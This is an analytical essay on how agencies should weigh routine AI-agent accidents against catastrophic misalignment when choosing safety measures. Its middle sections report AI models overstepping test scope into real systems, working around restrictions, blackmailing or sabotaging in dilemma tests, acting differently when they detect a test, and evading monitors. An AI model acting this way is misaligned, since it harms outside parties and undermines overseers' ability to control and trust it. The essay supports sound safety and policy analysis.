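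Voters may not be indifferent to preparation, though. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), reports that the public is more interested in preparation than legislators assume. Both findings could be true if voters can't tell whether the government has done enough, as with asteroid defence. Preparation for an AI catastrophe is harder to judge than preparation for floods or storms, which happen often enough for a government to estimate how much damage its work prevents.

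### The case that catastrophe gets too much attention

Many critics see the opposite bias, arguing that vivid stories about extinction draw attention away from harms that are already happening. A 2023 *Nature* editorial was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes it. Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that work on AI safety has overshadowed discrimination and other harms to Black people.

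The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true level is zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative by this definition, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty about it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

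Their main reason is that companies give a system important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well. If a robot sent to buy paperclips ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect defenders to have advantages such as being able to examine a model's internal workings. If they are right, gradual harms such as job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than a takeover.

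Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting numbers on the chance of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model. Yet a 17% estimate from a panel of experts looks the same as one based on crash records. If Chang and colleagues are right about how people use numbers, people could give more weight to a made-up probability than to a well-documented harm described in words.

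*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, rejects setting speculative risks aside as a separate category. It is right to do so, at least for anyone comparing expected harms. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk of catastrophe is zero and otherwise puts it at 1% a year. The overall chance is then 0.1% a year, so the expected harm from a $14.2 trillion catastrophe is $14.2 billion a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to these probabilities too, but an agency still has to decide how to spend its money even if it declines to choose any numbers.

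Their argument about gradual adoption is stronger, but it depends on early tests revealing the problem, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on people's freedom need a stronger justification when they are based on anticipated harm than when they are based on demonstrated harm. They don't apply this standard to spending, where it would always favour accidents over a catastrophe that has never happened. They want governments to spend more on resilience, such as helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, and they blame weak policymaking for the lack of such spending so far.

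### Testing whether catastrophe distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments run between February and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were in the United States, and the rest were in Britain. Some read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious those outcomes would be.

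Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. People rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect.

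This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about present harms, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions. Someone can worry more about both kinds of harm, but a research budget is limited, so money spent on one leaves less for the other. The experiments also didn't measure the effect of years of news coverage. Hoes was careful to say, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far when it treats the study as a refutation of the distraction claim in general.

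Campaigners have found that warnings of extinction do little to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages for advocacy groups and report that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Where research and regulation go

Silva and Oduro used AI models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. At the mainstream technical conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. This gives some support to the distraction claim, but the yearly number of ethics papers still almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213.

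Few of the safety papers in these figures focus on catastrophic risks. Of the 2,182 papers, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Many of the others studied how models work internally, which could help prevent a catastrophe but has other uses. The count leaves out work that companies and nonprofits publish outside conferences.

The papers' methods may show this bias more clearly than their topics do. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores, and only 0.8% used evidence from systems in real use. Researchers therefore seem to favour what a computer can score, which neglects the harm from both ordinary accidents and catastrophes.

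*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers form two largely separate groups, connected by only a few authors. Researchers in one group may therefore know little about how the other estimates harm.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 684 US federal documents on AI, including proposed laws that never passed.

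| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is incapable or unreliable | 261 | 71 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Overreliance on AI and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

Unreliable AI gets about seven times as many mentions as misaligned AI, as one would expect if regulators favoured familiar, countable failures. However, documents that mention either risk are about equally likely to include detailed measures for it, at 27% for unreliable AI and 26% for misaligned AI. The counts alone can't establish a bias, because nobody knows what the right ratio would be. Hung and colleagues caution that general laws may already cover a risk that AI documents rarely mention.

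Neither count measures spending. A better test of crowding out would track the budgets of individual funders and companies over several years to see whether spending on one kind of harm fell when spending on the other rose.

### Routine harms that nobody counts

Many everyday harms are hard to count too, as the last row of the table illustrates. If a junior accountant lets an agent check every invoice, she may never learn to spot a false one. The loss appears years later, when the agent makes a mistake and nobody in the office notices. No incident database would record the loss, and the company might not connect it with the agent.

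Experts seem to have trouble rating harms that are hard to quantify. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth in the panel's level of concern but only twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed part of what worried people, and they suspect that some experts focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify.

Small errors that nobody notices could add considerably to the accident total. If 0.1% of the 10 billion yearly tasks in the earlier example contained an unnoticed error that cost someone $50, the losses would add $500 million, or about 40%, to the $1.2 billion total. An analyst who corrects for measurability bias by raising only the catastrophe estimate would therefore leave these losses out of the comparison.

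Some precursors of catastrophe are fairly easy to count. A company can record how often its agents try to evade monitoring, just as BP could have recorded high liquid levels.

### Practical checks

An analyst should report both totals in the same form, as ranges. If the accident total is a single figure and the catastrophe total is a paragraph of warnings, readers will probably give the figure too much weight. For a catastrophe with 1 million deaths, the earlier figures give a range of $14 billion to $483 billion a year.

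Even a range can look too precise. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the chance that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe. That interval shows how much the average estimate might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for the possibility that experts in general are wrong, which could matter far more.

Each total should also come with a list of what it leaves out and a guess at the size and direction of the resulting error. For accidents, the list might include unnoticed errors, skills people lose by relying on agents, and incidents that companies did not disclose. For catastrophes, it might include kinds of disaster that nobody has modelled and losses with no agreed monetary value, such as the collapse of democracy.

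It also helps to write down in advance what evidence would change each estimate. The accident total should rise, for example, if an audit of randomly chosen tasks found losses in more than the assumed 1 in 100,000. If an agent in real use disabled its monitor and hid the evidence, an analyst should raise the estimated chance of catastrophe or explain why not. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend joint studies by researchers with opposing views, who could agree on such tests before seeing the results.

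The hotel experiment suggests one more check. An analyst could give half of a budget committee the accident losses in dollars and the catastrophe risk in words, and give the other half the reverse. If the two halves divided the money differently, the format would be affecting their decision.

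## Choosing safety measures that reduce both risks

An agency that can't tell which risk has the larger expected cost can still spend its money well on measures that reduce both. A lock on a live database, for example, stops both an agent that has misread its instructions and one with a harmful aim. Comparing the expected costs matters more for measures that reduce only one risk. The table sorts seven common measures by how they work.

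| Measure | How it prevents or limits accidents | If the agent's aim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can't reach what its task doesn't need | Still works while the limits hold |
| Backups and undo | People restore what the agent destroyed | Still works for data if the agent can't alter the backups |
| Logging | People find the cause and fix it | Works if someone reads records that the agent can't change |
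| Human approval | A person can stop a mistake before it takes effect | Works if the person doesn't depend on the agent's own account |
| Reliability training | The agent makes fewer slips | Doesn't help, and may make the agent more effective |
| Alignment training | The agent respects limits and asks when unsure | Addresses the cause, if the training carries over to new situations |
| Incident reporting | Other companies fix the same weakness | Gives early warning of behaviour that someone has detected |

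### Limits on what an agent can do

Narrow permissions and backups limit damage whatever its cause, so they are the best candidates for reducing both risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Without a connection, the model could not have affected outsiders, whether it had misunderstood the scope or ignored it.

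Access limits can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing either the security failure or the alignment problems might have prevented the harm.

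Two imperfect safeguards can therefore work well together. Suppose a network limit fails in 1 run in 100, and a connected model oversteps in 1 run in 5, roughly the rate in AISI's test. If the two are unrelated, the model oversteps in only 1 run in 500. But an agent with a harmful aim might look for gaps in its permissions, rather than meeting them by chance as an agent that makes mistakes does, so it could do damage more often than this estimate.

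Agents already try to get around some limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The known cases had minimal impact.

Backups protect against an agent with a harmful aim only if the agent can't delete them, as the agent at DataTalks.Club could. Even a perfect backup can't undo a leak of medical records, recover money that a stranger has spent or bring back someone who has died. Backups could therefore prevent a large share of the losses from accidents but a much smaller share of the losses in a catastrophe.

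### Measures that depend on people noticing

Logs help people prevent later accidents, but they don't stop the ones they record, and searching them thoroughly takes a lot of work. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 test transcripts, found three of the four break-ins but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

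That is decent evidence that such incidents were rare in the material Anthropic searched. But using one Claude model to review others is a weaker check for misalignment than for accidents, because the reviewer may be misaligned in the same way.

Logs of an agent's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. A record of which files an agent changed remains useful either way, but it only shows changes after they happen.

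Human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens. It works best against accidents when the person understands the request and has time to consider it. If the agent's aim is wrong, its description of the request may also be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data. The person therefore needs to see the proposed change itself and what it would affect. Reviewing every action would take too long, so it makes sense to require approval only for irreversible ones.

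Incident reports let companies learn from each other's incidents, whatever the agent was trying to do. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency whose website was involved in the cases from October. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was sensible, but it leaves other companies with less to learn from.

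### Reliability training

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined repeated runs of the same tasks by models from 11 families. Successful runs tended to use tools in similar ways. Agents sometimes failed tasks they could do because they drifted from this pattern gradually and partly at random. Training or guidance that keeps an agent closer to the pattern should help most with tasks it completes on only some runs, and less with tasks it always fails, because it lacks the ability to do those.

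Such training should reduce accidents, but it doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose an agent's plan has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. At 99% reliability per step, the plan succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. This improvement helps when the agent is moving a company's accounts to a new system, but it would also make a plan to take over a power grid more than twice as likely to succeed.

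### Does alignment training carry over?

Alignment training is meant to change an agent's aims. It can't cover every situation in which an agent might do something terrible, so its value depends on how well it transfers to new ones.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed the models in three fictional dilemmas, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and averaged the results across the dilemmas.

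| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

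The last row is the most surprising because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. That model also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas like the test. Training on those dilemmas lowered the test score but did not reduce misalignment on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because developers lose a way to detect the problem while most of it remains.

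Training on less similar material also helped. A model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical examples of good behaviour if they are first trained on different documents about how they should act, so the examples alone evidently allow more than one interpretation.

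Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some training can generalize far beyond the situations it covers, while Lindsey describes what often happens across a wider range of work. Lindsey's view deserves more weight when predicting what a new training method will do, because the paper highlights the methods that worked best.

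The incidents are also a reason for caution. Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet an early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for one of the four break-ins. Kutasov and colleagues had said they didn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Doing harm to complete a narrow task looks closer to that problem than to blackmail.

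The evidence is more encouraging for failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of the ten problems had a public test to improve on, and no such test exists for an aim that a model might act on only once it controlled something important.

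### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safety funding should go to improvements that wouldn't have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' safety test scores with their general capabilities and training compute. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability. If a more capable model would score better without any safety work, a better score is poor evidence that the safety work achieved anything.

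Ren and colleagues point out that a weak correlation with capability doesn't make a test good, since a test of nothing in particular would also correlate weakly. An improvement that correlates strongly with capability can still be valuable. If more capable agents delete fewer databases, their owners lose less. But it would be a mistake to count that improvement as progress against misalignment, which greater capability may make worse.

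Later work found that a safety score can also mislead when the model recognises that it is in a test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was part of the reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a misalignment score of 0%. When researchers suppressed that recognition inside the model, the score rose to about 8%. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two production models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test. An agency that funds alignment training should therefore pay for audits that the trainers haven't seen, and check whether the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

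### Will future failures look like industrial accidents?

The best mix of measures also depends on how future agents will fail. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident but will be less likely to consistently pursue a wrong aim. If they are right, more of the budget should go to measures against random errors.

They gave models at least 30 attempts at each question and calculated how much of the error was scattered:

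scattered share = variance / (bias² + variance)

A scattered share of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and a share of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The scattered share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This also held when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate.

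The effect of model size was less clear. In one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors on the hardest questions were somewhat less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective before they could pursue it consistently.

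Repeating the work helps when errors vary from one attempt to the next. Averaging several answers cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Actions such as deletions can't be averaged, but a company could have an agent propose an action five times and let it act only when all five proposals agree. This would catch many accidental errors, but not an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal, because all five runs would propose the same harmful act.

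In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, forum user RobertM objects that the share of a model's errors that are scattered is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has almost entirely scattered errors but could still be extremely good at achieving its aims. RobertM also reads the results on model size as tending to contradict the paper, with larger models mostly at least as consistent as smaller ones, and sees no basis for extending those results to superintelligent systems.

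In the comments on RobertM's post, a reply on behalf of the paper conceded that the accompanying blog post was sloppy and overstated what the results imply for alignment. But it defended the paper, arguing that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments. It also maintained that RobertM's imaginary model would be safer than one with consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies and from moment to moment.

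*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on longer reasoning. A long argument may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The errors would then scatter because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

The link between longer tasks and scattered errors still looks fairly solid for the models tested, but the prediction about future aims is much weaker. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were sound, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate where an objective is badly specified. The measured cheating rates and the reward-seeking experiments suggest that badly specified objectives are common enough to matter. Consistent errors can also be a serious problem even when they are rare. If 99.9% of 100,000 yearly failures are scattered, the other 100 are consistent, and one of those could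 do more harm than all the other failures combined.

### What industrial safety suggests

Factory managers have long asked whether preventing small accidents also prevents large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, reported that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor injuries would reduce major ones in proportion.

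Heinrich relied on reports by supervisors, who generally blamed workers without investigating the causes in detail. Later figures also fit the theory badly. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, private employers recorded 5.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2003 but only 2.4 in 2023. The rate of fatal work injuries fell much less, from 4.0 to 3.5 per 100,000 workers. Some of the difference could come from employers recording fewer minor injuries, but the two rates probably don't simply move together.

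Preventing minor injuries may not prevent many serious ones if the two have different main causes. Suppose a plant has 100 minor injuries a year, 95 from falls and 5 from chemical leaks. Falls also cause an average of 0.5 serious injuries a year, and leaks cause 3. If better flooring prevents 80% of the falls, minor injuries drop from 100 to 24 a year, but serious injuries drop only from 3.5 to 3.1.

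The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which had a good injury record, fits this pattern. The fuel escaped from a drum that vented into the open air, and the people who died were in or near temporary office trailers close by. Burning off the fuel in a flare or putting the trailers elsewhere would probably have saved them, whatever had caused the overflow. Narrow permissions and protected backups likewise limit the damage from an AI agent without anyone having to predict the cause.

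Heinrich's idea should hold for agents when small and large losses share a cause. A company that stops its agents from reaching live databases prevents both minor and ruinous deletions. Updating a widely used model in stages would reduce both small and catastrophic shared failures. The idea should fail when the causes differ, for example if most accidents came from misread files and a catastrophe came from an agent's hidden aim.

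Small incidents may be more informative about agents than about factories, because the model that tidies a folder may also run a power grid. A misaligned act in the folder is therefore evidence about how the model would act on the grid, whereas a worker's sprained ankle isn't evidence about the condition of a fuel tower. But small incidents may also be less informative about agents, because a model might behave better when it is being observed, while the condition of a fuel tower doesn't depend on whether inspectors are present.

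### A small budget

Suppose an agency can spend $10 million a year on one of three programmes. Accidents cost $100 million a year, and a misalignment catastrophe would kill 1 million people, a loss of $14.2 trillion. The programme effects given here are invented. The first programme narrows agents' permissions and protects backups, which prevents 36% of accident losses and removes 2% of the chance of catastrophe. The second, reliability training, prevents 40% of accident losses but doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. The third, alignment research, removes 4% of the chance of catastrophe but prevents no accidents.

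| Programme | Yearly benefit if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year | If it is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and backups | $38.8 million | $64.4 million | $320 million |
| Reliability training | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Alignment research | $5.7 million | $56.8 million | $568 million |

Permissions and backups, which reduce both risks, are the best choice only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is between about 1 in 71,000 and 1 in 7,900. They are slightly worse than reliability training at 1 in 100,000 and clearly worse than alignment research at 1 in 1,000.

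With $20 million, the agency can pay for two programmes. Their benefits overlap because they can't both prevent the same loss. Permissions and backups reduce the cost of accidents to $64 million, so adding reliability training saves another $25.6 million instead of the $40 million it would save alone. Even with this overlap, the best pair includes permissions and backups at all three chances of catastrophe. The agency still needs an estimate of that chance to choose the second programme, which should be reliability training at 1 in 100,000 and alignment research at the two higher chances.

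### When fewer accidents lead to wider access

Companies may respond to a good accident record by giving agents more access and less supervision, but the budget example holds their use of agents constant. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so the difference partly reflects a change in how they supervised it, not only less supervision.

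Wider access could cancel the benefit of reliability training. In the example, the training saves $40 million a year. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 1 in 10,000, each 1% relative increase in that chance adds $14.2 million of expected harm, so an increase of 2.8%, to about 1 in 9,730, would cancel the savings. If the chance starts at 1 in 100,000, it would have to rise by 28% to cancel them.

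Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to hand over decisions to AI agents gradually, which would protect them from agents that often make mistakes. It would offer less protection from a reliable agent with a wrong aim, which could build the same clean record as a safe agent and be given the same access. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones, so even a deserved good record may not carry over to the next model.

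An agency could reduce this problem by funding reliability training only for companies that keep their agents' permissions narrow as the agents improve. Insurers could set the same condition. Before giving an agent control of payments or a power supply, a company would then need separate evidence, such as audits of how the agent behaves with that access in a simulation. The condition would delay some useful work, and the agency should count that delay as a drawback.
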